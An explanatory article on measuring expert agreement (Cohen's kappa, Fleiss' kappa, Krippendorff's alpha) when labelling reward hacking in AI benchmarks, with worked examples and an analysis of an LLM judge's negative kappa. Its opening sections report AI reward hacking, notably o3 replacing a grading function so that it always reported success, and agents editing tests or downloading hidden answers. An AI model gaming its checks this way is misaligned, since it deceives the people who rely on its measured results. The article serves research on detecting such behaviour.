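# Agreement among experts who label reward hacking, and what a low kappa means for a benchmark's ground truth

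## What are experts judging when they label reward hacking?

Reward hacking happens when an AI system scores well on the measure its designers gave it without achieving what they wanted. The measure might be a game score, a set of automated software tests or a rating from another model. Researchers call it the proxy reward because it stands in for the true objective, which is harder to compute. In examples from *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing tests stand in for working code. To study how often AI systems hack, researchers build benchmarks, which here means collections of recorded runs, each labeled for whether it contains a hack. Somebody has to decide on those labels, usually by reading the runs.

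The standard example of reward hacking is a boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent learned to play the game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn reward. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) later explained the case through reward shaping, the practice of giving some reward along the way to make learning easier. The points for targets changed the optimal behaviour from racing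 to circling.

In programming, the counterpart is an agent that edits the tests it must pass. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents coding problems in which an agent can do this or write the expected answers into its program. Agents also tamper with grading in environments that weren't built as traps. *METR's Observations of Reward Hacking in Recent Frontier Models* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts a report on OpenAI's model o3 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. On one task, o3 had to produce solutions to programming-contest problems. It replaced the grading function with one that always reported success and submitted a trivial program for every problem, which gave it a measured accuracy of 100%.

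There is a formal definition too. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. A proxy is hackable as soon as there are two policies (ways of behaving) that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

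where $J$ is the expected total reward of a policy. Their illustration is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the robot earns reward for the attic only, then cleaning the attic beats cleaning the other two rooms, 1 to 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms, 2 to 1. Reward it for the attic and the bedroom and no such reversal is possible. But the escape is narrow. Over the set of all policies that may involve chance, Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, which makes it useless as a target.

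So nearly every proxy is hackable in principle, but this doesn't help much with labelling, because the definition compares policies under two known reward functions. A person labelling a benchmark has the record of one run, and often nobody has written down the true reward.

### One name for two things

The boat and o3 cases are both called reward hacking. The boat was rewarded for its score in training, which caused the circling, but o3 received no reward for its score when METR tested it. METR notes this in a footnote but follows the common usage, and it treats cheating on its tests as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training.

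That inference is plausible, but a model could also learn persistence from a sound training reward and then cheat when a task is too hard for it. Conversely, a training reward that favours agreeable answers can teach a model to flatter without the model gaming any test. The claim that a model exploited a flaw in its training reward therefore needs different evidence from the claim that it cheated on the task in front of it. Judging the first requires the training reward and some account of the training process, while the task instructions and the record of the run may be enough to judge the second. Some researchers would keep "reward hacking" for the first and use another word for the second, but the literature currently uses it for both. A rater who reads the output of a finished model can mostly judge only the second.

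Related terms are also used inconsistently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, reward overoptimization, specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and reward tampering as synonyms or close relatives. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) says reward hacking is also known as specification gaming, but then makes specification gaming one of six categories of reward hacking. A rater who has read widely might reasonably treat specification gaming as either a synonym for reward hacking or one type of it.

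### From a run to a reference label

Raters label a trajectory, which is the record of one run, including the agent's actions, its outputs and, where the developers kept it, its reasoning. In reinforcement learning, this is usually called an episode. Projects label trajectories in broadly similar ways.

Labelling starts with choosing which trajectories to read. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) narrowed more than 31,000 public agent runs to 456 labelled ones. METR used two filters to choose which o3 runs a human would read. On one group of tasks it looked for suspiciously high scores, and on another it had a second language model report suspected cheating. When METR tried both filters on the same set of runs by an older model, both found the same two hacks, the language-model filter alone found two more, and the score filter alone found one. If a filter misses a hack, no rater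 sees the run, and it is counted as clean.

Next the raters get a rubric, a written specification of what counts, which has to settle questions that the one-line definition leaves open. Zheng and colleagues found that existing benchmarks differ on whether to count a failed attempt at an exploit, a minor breach of the task's constraints, or an honest solution that follows an abandoned exploit. So they relabelled everything under one specification and kept the source data's original labels only for comparison. Besides giving a yes-or-no label, their raters mark the first attempt, the first success and the property of the task that made the exploit possible. They count repeated tries through one channel as a single exploit and unrelated routes as separate ones.

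Experts then have to read the transcript, which can be very long. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces *HackBench*, a collection of 169 trajectories of agents doing machine-learning research, and reports that the median trajectory is over a million characters long and contains 264 commands. The median number of hacking commands is one. In 128 of the 169 trajectories, the researchers had planted the hack themselves, so they knew where to look. A transcript also leaves out much of what happened on the machine that ran the test. Zheng and colleagues report that raters could decide how to label some failed attempts only because the scoring records had survived.

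Raters work separately at this stage, and there are usually three. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026), three software engineers labeled synthetic coding trajectories for the TRACE benchmark. Each engineer judged whether a hack was present, what type it was, how realistic the conversation seemed and how hard the hack was to spot. In BenchShield, the person who contributed a trajectory first proposes a label, and three raters then review the record independently of one another. If the raters could see the proposed label, some of their agreement would come from deferring to it.

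When raters disagree, adjudication settles the label by a vote, a discussion or a further reader. *OSReward* (2026) describes a version of this for a related job, judging whether computer-use agents had completed their tasks. Disagreements among three raters went to a second review, and the reviewers discarded trajectories with remaining quality problems rather than force a label on them. The labelling, the review and a later re-check of hard cases took roughly 800 human hours.

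The final result is one label per trajectory. The benchmark treats this reference label as the correct answer, and papers often call it ground truth.

Combining the raters' labels by majority vote hides their disagreements. Suppose three raters read two trajectories. All three call the first a hack. Two call the second a hack, and the third thinks it a legitimate shortcut. Both trajectories are then labeled as hacks, and anyone who downloads the finished dataset can't tell that the raters disagreed about the second. The dissenter's reason is also lost, though it may have been a good one. If it was about the rubric rather than the run, it would apply to many other trajectories as well.

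Deshpande and colleagues removed the samples that their engineers rejected, about 19% of those reviewed. The engineers rejected samples more often in the more subjective categories. The 517 trajectories that remain are therefore probably cleaner than the set the engineers first saw, but also probably easier to agree on than the runs a detector would encounter in use.

### What the labels are for

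The simplest use of the labels is to measure prevalence, here the share of trajectories that contain reward hacking. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, had experts label 2,156 reinforcement-learning episodes and found hacking in 21.3% of them. METR found it in 39 of 128 o3 runs on one suite of research-engineering tasks (about 30%) and in 8 of 1,087 on a broader suite (0.7%). In BenchShield, 314 of 456 trajectories (69%) contain it. Each figure measures prevalence in a different collection. The BenchShield set mixes hacks that arose unprompted with hacks that researchers deliberately elicited, so its 69% is weak evidence of how often agents hack in general. The share in TRACE, 268 of 517, is even weaker evidence because its makers had a model write the trajectories.

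Researchers also use labels to rank training algorithms and models by how often they hack. Akter and colleagues compared training algorithms and found hacking in 26.4% of episodes for the most hack-prone and 17.8% for the least. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable language models hack more. A study by the software company Cursor found that they generally do, with OpenAI's GPT models as the exception. The ImpossibleBench paper found the same trend, but with Anthropic's Claude models as the exception, and the SpecBench paper found the opposite trend. Differences between the tasks might explain all of the disagreement, but differences in what each team counted as a hack could also contribute, and the published rates alone aren't enough to separate the two.

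The third use is scoring automatic detectors, programs that flag suspicious trajectories so that people don't have to read them all. Two numbers do most of the work. Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it flags:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts true positives (hacks that the detector flagged), $FP$ false positives (clean runs that it flagged) and $FN$ false negatives (hacks that it missed). Akter and colleagues report 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for their detector. About 459 of the 2,156 episodes (21.3%) contain hacks, so the detector would catch around 375, miss 84 and wrongly flag about 103 clean runs. These counts assume that the reference labels are correct. If the experts overlooked a hack and the detector flagged it, it would count as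 a false positive.

Many detectors are now LLM judges, which are large language models that researchers prompt to label trajectories in place of human raters. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding agent, includes the prompt for one. Simple rules first pick out candidate runs, and the judge then checks each candidate against a rubric and returns a verdict with codes for the type of hack. The prompt states that "Most candidates are false positives" and includes an instruction to discard those. This makes sense for a second-stage filter, but it pushes the judge towards rejecting candidates, whereas human raters working from a neutral rubric get no such push. Gabor and colleagues checked an LLM judge against human review and found it highly effective in unambiguous cases, which leaves open how well it handles ambiguous ones.

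Agreement among judges and other detectors is easy to mistake for agreement among experts, but neither is evidence about the other. Shihab and colleagues could not afford expert labels for a further 13,091 episodes, so they counted an episode as hacked when at least three of their six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and compute no accuracy figures from those episodes. Six detectors built by one team can easily share a blind spot, though human experts can share one too.

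### Why anyone measures agreement

There is no independent measurement of reward hacking to check the reference labels against. One task in BenchShield asks an agent to work out which telecom billing records belong to the same customer. In one run the agent built a method for matching the records, and in another it downloaded the hidden answers from a public website and reformatted them. Both runs earned the same reward, and the second broke no technical barrier. To call the second run a hack, someone has to judge what the downloaded files were and whether the task allowed their use.

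Even the true objective may be decided by expert agreement. To define the objective of each of their environments, Shihab and colleagues asked three researchers and two industry practitioners to propose objectives independently, then ran three rounds of rating until at least 80% of them agreed. The experts who later looked for hacking compared behaviour with the objectives these other experts had agreed on.

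Researchers can test whether labels are reliable, meaning that repeated labelling gives the same result, by giving a second expert the same trajectory and rubric, hiding the first expert's answer and comparing the two labels. Agreement doesn't show that the labels are valid, meaning that they capture the concept people care about, because experts who misread the rubric in the same way will still agree. Disagreement is more informative, because if a trajectory either is or isn't a hack under a given definition, two experts who label it differently can't both be right. Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for the matches expected by chance.

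## How does kappa measure agreement?

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of trajectories to which two raters gave the same label. Early studies of agreement relied on it, as Banerjee recounts in *Beyond kappa* (1999). But two raters will match on some trajectories even if their labels have nothing to do with what is in the transcripts. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic that discounts those matches:

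$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is $(P_o - P_e)/(1 - P_e)$, where $P_o$ is the observed agreement, the share of trajectories on which the raters match, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The denominator is the most agreement beyond chance that the raters could reach, and the numerator is how much they did reach. Kappa is 1 if they always match, 0 if they match exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative if they match less often than that.

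### A worked example

Suppose two experts, A and B, read the same 100 trajectories independently and label each one as a hack or as clean.

| | B: hack | B: clean | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: hack** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **A: clean** | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| **B's total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The experts match on the 20 trajectories that both call hacks and the 65 that both call clean, so $P_o$ = 0.85.

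The totals in the margins give $P_e$. Expert A flags 30% of the trajectories and expert B flags 25%. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, B would flag a quarter of A's hacks, just as B flags a quarter of everything. Both would then say "hack" on 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of the trajectories, and both would say "clean" on 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. Adding these gives $P_e$ = 0.60, and so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = \frac{0.25}{0.40} = 0.625$$

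In whole trajectories, chance accounts for 60 matches, leaving 40 that the experts could gain by reading the transcripts in the same way, and they gained 25 of those.

The raw figure of 85% makes agreement look stronger than the kappa of 0.625 does, largely because neither expert flagged the trajectory in 65 of the 85 matches. At least one expert flagged 35 trajectories, and both flagged only 20 of those.

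### What "chance" means

$P_e$ is the agreement that would result if each expert kept the same number of "hack" labels but assigned them to trajectories at random. If A's 30 and B's 25 "hack" labels were assigned this way, the two experts would agree on 60 of every 100 trajectories on average. Flagging a similar number of trajectories is therefore not enough to raise kappa above zero, because the experts have to flag the same ones more often than they would by chance.

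This correction matters most when nearly all the trajectories are innocent, because two raters who call almost everything clean will almost always agree. A survey of these statistics, Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), repeats an example in which 95% of items belong to one category. Chance alone produces 90.5% agreement in that example, so raters who match on 90% of items do slightly worse than chance. On METR's broader suite of tasks, 0.7% of o3's runs contained a hack. Two raters who each flagged runs at random at that rate would agree on over 98% of them. Kappa can even be negative when raw agreement is high. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.5% agreement and a kappa of −0.01 between an LLM judge and the majority label of three people.

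Chance agreement also depends on the number of categories. Raters who choose at random between two equally common categories match half the time, and with three they match a third of the time. So raw agreement on whether a run contains a hack isn't comparable with raw agreement on which type of hack it contains.

There is more than one way to model chance, though. Artstein and Poesio compare kappa with two older coefficients that use the same formula and differ only in $P_e$:

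- S assumes that a rater acting by chance would use every category equally often. In the worked example this makes $P_e$ 0.50 and S 0.70. Anyone can raise S by adding categories to the rubric that no rater will ever use.
- Scott's pi (π) assumes that all raters share one underlying rate, which it estimates by pooling their labels. The pooled rate in the example is 27.5%, and π is 0.624.

Kappa keeps a separate rate for each rater, which some statisticians think is a mistake. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that this lets systematic disagreement raise kappa. Suppose that in the worked example, all 15 disputed trajectories were ones that A flagged and B didn't, so that A flags 35 and B flags 20. Expert A is then plainly using a looser standard. Raw agreement is still 85% and π is still 0.624, but kappa rises from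 0.625 to 0.634.

Artstein and Poesio accept the arithmetic but find it less paradoxical than it looks. They imagine an investor with two advisers, an optimist who tends to recommend buying and a pessimist who tends to recommend selling. When both say "buy", the advice is worth more than the same advice from two optimists. On this view, kappa helps show how far to trust the labels on which these particular raters agree, while π is the better guide to whether other raters would reproduce the labels. A benchmark's users mostly want to know whether the labels are reproducible, which is an argument for π or for Krippendorff's alpha, described below. In practice the choice seldom matters much. When raters agree reasonably well, kappa and π typically differ only in the third decimal place or by a little more, and the gap shrinks as the number of raters grows.

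### More than two raters

Cohen's formula is for two raters, but labelling projects usually have three. One option is to compute kappa for each pair and average the results. The other is Fleiss' kappa, which counts the pairs of raters who agree on each trajectory. A trajectory scores 1 if all three raters agree and 1/3 if they split two to one, because only one of the three pairs then agrees.

Suppose three experts label 100 trajectories. All three call 15 of them hacks and 65 of them clean. On another 10, two of the three say "hack", and on the last 10 only one does. Observed agreement is (80 + 20/3)/100, or about 0.867. The experts gave 75 "hack" labels out of 300, a rate of 25%, so $P_e$ = 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. Fleiss' kappa is therefore 0.64. A paper could also accurately describe these labels as "80% unanimous" or "87% pairwise agreement".

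Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's π rather than Cohen's κ, because it estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels. Every trajectory needs the same number of labels, but the raters can differ, so it suits projects that draw three raters from a larger team. Averaged pairwise kappa requires knowing who gave which label. Artstein and Poesio prefer the generalised coefficients to an average over pairs. The separate pairwise values are still worth reporting, because they can reveal that two experts agree closely and a third reads the rubric differently, which a single figure hides.

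### Ordered scales and missing labels

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement as equally bad. That is reasonable for yes-or-no labels, but less so for a scale such as "clean", "suspicious" and "hack", where confusing neighbours is a smaller error than confusing the extremes. Cohen introduced weighted kappa for this in 1968. Each pair of labels gets a penalty, usually larger the further apart they are on the scale, and

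$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{observed average penalty}}{\text{average penalty expected by chance}}$$

The weighting can change the result a lot. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, use diagnoses by two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans. Each reviewed the records of the same 149 Winnipeg patients and classified every patient as having certain, probable, possible or doubtful multiple sclerosis. They chose the same class for only 64 patients (43%), and the published counts give an unweighted kappa of 0.21. But in 33 of the 85 disagreements, they were just one step apart, with the Winnipeg neurologist choosing "certain" and the other "probable". With a penalty of one for each step along the scale, weighted kappa is 0.38.

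Weighting only makes sense if the labels have an order. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, had five experts rate a drug-discovery assistant's answers on four dimensions. One was whether the assistant kept to its intended scope, with the labels "below target", "on target" and "above target". The two off-target labels are opposite failures, so the three labels don't run from bad to good, and Granqvist and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted kappa is not strictly appropriate there. Types of reward hack have the same problem, because no obvious ranking puts editing the tests closer to hard-coding the answers than to downloading them.

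Krippendorff's alpha (α) covers all of these cases, and it also copes with missing labels, which are likely when transcripts run to a million characters. It starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average difference between labels on the same trajectory and $D_e$ is the average difference between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. For the two experts above, with 15 disputed trajectories and a pool of 55 "hack" and 145 "clean" labels, this becomes

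$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{(200 - 1) \times 15}{55 \times 145} = 0.626$$

which is almost the same as their kappa.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, calculates α for 12 items and four observers, with 7 of the 48 labels missing. Every item with at least two labels contributes, and items with more labels get more weight. The one item with a single label drops out because there is no other label to compare it with. The result also depends on how the user chooses to measure the difference between two labels. α is 0.743 if the labels are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, 0.849 if they are treated as points on an evenly spaced scale, and 0.797 if they are treated as quantities with a true zero.

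These figures all describe the same labels, so readers need to know which difference function a paper used to calculate alpha. Researchers should choose the function based on the nature of the labels, before seeing the results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to choose whichever function gives an alpha above 0.8.

### Kappa for a single category

A benchmark that sorts hacks into types can have good agreement overall and poor agreement on one type. In a later chapter on the subject, Artstein warns that global coefficients may hide such variation between labels, as well as between items and raters. The remedy is to compute a separate kappa for each category by merging all the other categories into one and applying the usual formula to the resulting two-by-two table.

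In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two coders sort 100 utterances into statements, requests for information and checks. They agree on 46 statements, 32 requests and 10 checks. Coder A labels the other 12 as requests, while coder B labels six of those as statements and six as checks. Overall kappa is 0.80. Calculated separately for each category, it is 0.88 for statements, 0.75 for requests and 0.74 for checks. Checks have the lowest kappa, even though they are involved in only half as many disagreements as requests, because there are so few of them to agree on.

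The overall kappa is always a weighted average of the category kappas $\kappa_k$:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_k (1 - P_{e,k})\,\kappa_k}{\sum_k (1 - P_{e,k})}$$

where $P_{e,k}$ is the chance agreement for category $k$ against all others. Rare categories have chance agreement close to 1, so they carry little weight. In the example this hardly matters, since the plain average of the three is 0.79. In a taxonomy with one common, obvious type of hack and several rare, contentious ones, the overall figure will mostly reflect the obvious type.

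Some studies ask a separate question about each category or dimension and then pool all the answers before computing kappa. This can inflate the result much more. Suppose two raters answer two yes-or-no questions about each of 100 trajectories. The first is whether the agent opened the test files, which is nearly always true, and the second is whether it disabled them, which is nearly always false. Each rater answers at random, saying "yes" to the first question 90% of the time and to the second 10% of the time. They match on 82% of trajectories for each question, as chance predicts, so both kappas are 0. When the answers are pooled, half of them are "yes", so expected agreement falls to 50% while observed agreement stays at 82%. The pooled kappa is therefore 0.64, even though the raters agree only that the first behavior is common and the second is rare.

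Granqvist and colleagues found a milder version of this in their data. Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for the completeness of the assistant's answers but only 0.12 to 0.27 for the other three dimensions, an average of about 0.3 across all four. Pooling the four dimensions gave 0.54. The researchers point out the cause and advise reading the dimensions separately.

### How uncertain a kappa is

Checking labels twice is expensive, so agreement figures often come from small samples. For a reasonably large number of trajectories $N$, a simple approximation to kappa's standard error is

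$$SE \approx \frac{1}{1 - P_e}\sqrt{\frac{P_o(1 - P_o)}{N}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimated kappa. For the two experts and their 100 trajectories, the standard error is 0.089 and the interval runs from 0.45 to 0.80. With 1,000 trajectories and the same proportions, the standard error would be 0.028 and the interval would run from 0.57 to 0.68. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many trajectories.

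Kappas for single categories are even less precise, because they depend on a handful of cases. In the utterance example, the kappa of 0.74 for checks has an interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.94. If each category has only ten or twenty members, a ranking of categories by rater agreement can easily be noise.

Researchers can also estimate a confidence interval by bootstrapping instead of using a formula. They draw a new sample of the same size from the labelled trajectories, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recompute the coefficient. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Hayes and Krippendorff illustrate a version of this method with 40 newspaper articles that five observers rated on a four-point scale. Some ratings were missing, and the data contained 239 pairs of judgments. Alpha was 0.76, with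 an interval of 0.71 to 0.81. From the same resampling, they estimated a probability of about 95% that the true value was below 0.80 and about 1% that it was below 0.70.

That interval is surprisingly narrow for 40 articles. Having five observers helps narrow it, but Hayes and Krippendorff also resample pairs of judgments rather than whole articles. Pairs from the same article overlap, so they carry less information than the same number of independent pairs would. Resampling whole articles would probably give a wider interval.

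Neither method accounts for which raters were chosen. The five experts in Granqvist and colleagues' study each marked from 1 to 13 of the same 30 answers as "below target". A team that recruited only two of those five could have reported quite different agreement depending on which two, and no interval computed from their labels would have shown that variation.

Software often prints a p-value next to kappa to test whether agreement is better than chance. This test is of little use here because experts who have read the same rubric and transcripts should easily agree more often than chance. How far they fall short of perfect agreement matters more.

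### What counts as low?

Most papers describe kappa with a word, usually one from Landis and Koch. They call values below 0 "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They offer no evidence for these boundaries. They say their aim was consistent wording, and they describe the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" but useful as benchmarks for discussing the neurologists' diagnoses. Even for those diagnoses, the kappa for the Winnipeg patients, 0.208 to three decimals, falls in the gap between "slight" and "fair".

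Medical researchers also use a scale from Joseph Fleiss that has only three grades. *Inter-Rater Reliability of Collateral Status Assessment Based on CT Angiography* lists them as poor below 0.4, fair to good from 0.4 up to 0.75, and excellent at 0.75 or above.

Klaus Krippendorff's cut-offs come from content analysis, in which researchers draw conclusions directly from labelled texts. In a 1980 textbook, he treated values above 0.8 as good reliability and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio describe how computational linguists adopted both numbers as targets after an influential 1996 article by Jean Carletta. Krippendorff had heavily hedged the lower number, and he later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

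| κ | Landis and Koch | Fleiss | Krippendorff's cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | fair | poor | too low for tentative conclusions |
| 0.50 | moderate | fair to good | too low for tentative conclusions |
| 0.625 | substantial | fair to good | too low for tentative conclusions |
| 0.75 | substantial | excellent | tentative conclusions only |
| 0.85 | almost perfect | excellent | good reliability |

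So a kappa of 0.75 can be excellent, substantial or not enough for a firm conclusion, depending on the scale. Artstein and Poesio are closer to Krippendorff. In their own annotation projects, only values above 0.8 corresponded to labels of reasonable quality, and they suggest 0.8 if a threshold is needed. But they doubt that one threshold suits every purpose, since linguists have built useful collections on difficult material with agreement of about 0.7. They would rather researchers report how the raters worked and publish the full table of labels.

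Some judgments may also be too hard for experts to reach a kappa of 0.8. Granqvist and colleagues repeated five questions in their study, and the experts' agreement with their own earlier answers was only 0.69 on weighted kappa. Five questions is a tiny sample, but if experts don't agree with themselves more than that, different experts probably can't reach 0.8 without a clearer rubric.

The case for the stricter standard is that researchers use reward hacking benchmarks much as content analysts use their data, drawing conclusions directly from the labels, such as that a model hacks in 20% of runs. Landis and Koch's terms were not meant to certify data for that purpose, so "substantial agreement" in a benchmark paper is weak reassurance.

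A kappa value is more informative when translated into what it implies for the trajectories. Suppose two experts each flag 20 runs out of 100, and 16 of these are the same runs. They match on 92 runs and would be expected to match on 68 by chance, so kappa is 0.75. Both experts would report a hacking rate of 20%, because their disagreements cancel out in that figure. But they disagree about 8 of the 24 runs that at least one of them flagged. Whatever label the scales give this kappa, agreement is low for checking whether a detector is right about a particular run, because a third of the suspected hacks are in dispute.

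## Can kappa be low when raters mostly agree?

Yes, this happens most easily when hacks are rare. Suppose two experts label two collections of 1,000 trajectories and agree on 950 in each. Each expert flags half the trajectories as hacks in the first collection and 3% in the second.

| | Hacks common | Hacks rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "hack" | 475 | 5 |
| Only A says "hack" | 25 | 25 |
| Only B says "hack" | 25 | 25 |
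| Both say "clean" | 475 | 945 |
| Raw agreement, $P_o$ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance agreement, $P_e$ | 0.50 | 0.942 |
| **Kappa** | **0.90** | **0.14** |

Rewriting kappa in terms of disagreement makes the reason easier to see:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1 - P_o}{1 - P_e}$$

These experts disagree on 50 trajectories, which is a tenth of the 500 expected if they had flagged half the trajectories at random, but nearly as many as the 58 or so expected if they had flagged 3% at random. As a category gets rarer, the disagreement expected by chance, $1 - P_e$, approaches zero, so a few real disagreements are enough to make kappa low.

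When hacks are rare, a few changed labels can also shift kappa substantially. Suppose the experts review ten of their 50 disputed trajectories, five that only the first expert had called hacks and five that only the second had, and now both call all ten hacks. Raw agreement rises from 95% to 96% in either collection. Kappa rises from 0.90 to 0.92 where hacks are common, but from 0.14 to 0.41 where they are rare. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that kappa typically has large standard errors when categories are this uneven.

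### When raters use different thresholds

Kappa also depends on whether the raters flag at similar rates. Statisticians call a difference in these rates bias, without implying that either rater is wrong. If expert A flags 55 trajectories and expert B flags 5, they must disagree on at least 50, even if A also flagged all five of B's. The totals therefore put a ceiling on raw agreement, and so on kappa:

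$$\kappa_{\max} = \frac{P_{\max} - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_{\max} = \sum_k \min(p_{A,k},\, p_{B,k})$$

Here $p_{A,k}$ and $p_{B,k}$ are the shares of trajectories that A and B put in category $k$. With 55 and 5 flags out of 1,000, $P_{\max}$ is 0.95 and $P_e$ is 0.941, so kappa can't exceed 0.16. The ceiling is much higher when the rates are close. It is 0.875 for the experts in the earlier worked example, who flagged 30 and 25 trajectories out of 100.

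Now suppose that A did flag all five of B's trajectories, plus 50 more. The two still match on 950 out of 1,000, and kappa is 0.16, the highest it can be when A flags 55 and B flags five. The experts here may agree on what a hack is and differ only on how much evidence they require before flagging one. If so, a clearer rule about borderline cases could remove most of the disagreement. Kappa is almost the same in the rare-hack table, at 0.14, but there the experts flag equally often and pick different trajectories, so changing how much evidence they require wouldn't help much.

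Some researchers divide kappa by its maximum to remove the effect of thresholds. In this example, that would give a perfect 1.0 for two experts who disagree about 50 of 55 suspected hacks. The maximum is useful for diagnosing a disagreement, but it is a poor reason to raise the reported kappa.

Oddly, kappa rose slightly, from 0.14 to 0.16, when all 50 disagreements were in the same direction. Hayes and Krippendorff object to this effect, and Warrens proved in *A Formal Proof of a Paradox Associated with Cohen's Kappa* that it is general. For a fixed level of raw agreement, raters with similar totals get a lower kappa than raters with different ones. Different thresholds limit how high kappa can go, but they also reduce the agreement expected by chance, so the same number of disagreements lowers kappa slightly less.

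The effect on kappa of raters having different rates of positive labels can look larger than it is. Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, compares two experiments with 60% raw agreement. Kappa is 0.13 when one rater labels 60% of cases positive and the other labels 70%, and 0.26 when the rates are 60% and 30%. But the average rate also falls, from 65% to 45%. Scott's pi, which estimates chance agreement from that average alone, rises from 0.12 to 0.19, so the change in prevalence accounts for a good part of the gap in kappa.

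### An LLM judge with a kappa below zero

SWE-Misbehavior, the October 2026 benchmark by Do and colleagues, shows both effects in real labels. It covers coding agents that overstep their task, for example by changing files they weren't asked to change. To find out whether LLM judges could do some of the labelling, the researchers had three people with AI research experience independently answer four yes-or-no questions about each of 200 runs. The figures below compare the people's majority labels with the answers of Google's Gemini-3-Flash.

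| Type of misbehaviour | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Reading too few or too many files | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| Failing to follow the instructions | 72.0% | 0.37 |
| Changing the computing environment needlessly | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| Using excessive resources | 93.5% | −0.02 |

Do and colleagues attribute the last two kappas largely to prevalence. Agents rarely change system settings or run out of time while completing a function or moving a file, so nearly every label is "no violation". They also read the judges' reasoning and found that most disagreements were in runs with exceptionally long logs, where they suspect the judges lose track of what has happened.

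The prevalence explanation is arithmetically correct, but it makes the judge sound better than it was. The published figures are enough to reconstruct the table for environment changes, provided the kappas use the same majority labels as the percentages. Raw agreement of 92.5% means Gemini and the people disagreed on 15 of 200 runs. They flagged no runs in common, because even one would have made Gemini's kappa positive, and it was −0.01. Another judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also had a kappa of −0.01 but disagreed with the people on only four runs, so the people flagged at most three. These figures fit only if the people flagged one run and Gemini flagged 14 others.

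One true case is almost no evidence of how many violations Gemini misses. The fourteen unconfirmed flags are better evidence about its precision. If one in five of its flags were correct by the human raters' standard, the chance that all 14 would go unconfirmed would be only about 4%. The human raters could also be wrong, since they had to read the same long logs. Either way, the 92.5% agreement comes almost entirely from runs that neither Gemini nor the human raters flagged.

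Differences in the raters' thresholds also limit kappa here. The people flagged one run and Gemini flagged 14, so kappa could not have been higher than 0.13 even if Gemini had found the run that the people flagged. For excessive resource use, the same arithmetic gives two or three flags from the people and ten or eleven from Gemini, again with none in common. The instructions may explain some of that gap, because Do and colleagues told the people to label ambiguous cases of resource use as clean, but Gemini's prompt contains no such rule.

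Prevalence explains much less about the other two questions. Gemini and the people disagreed in 56 of the 200 runs about whether the agent had followed its instructions, so even their raw agreement was modest. On file reading, Claude matched the people 85% of the time, but its kappa was 0.08. Gemini's kappa was 0.85 on the same runs and human labels, so rare categories can't account for the difference. Gemini's figures imply that a judge who gave every run the more common label would have matched the people about 86% of the time. Claude's low kappa reflects that it did no better than this.

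### Adjusted coefficients

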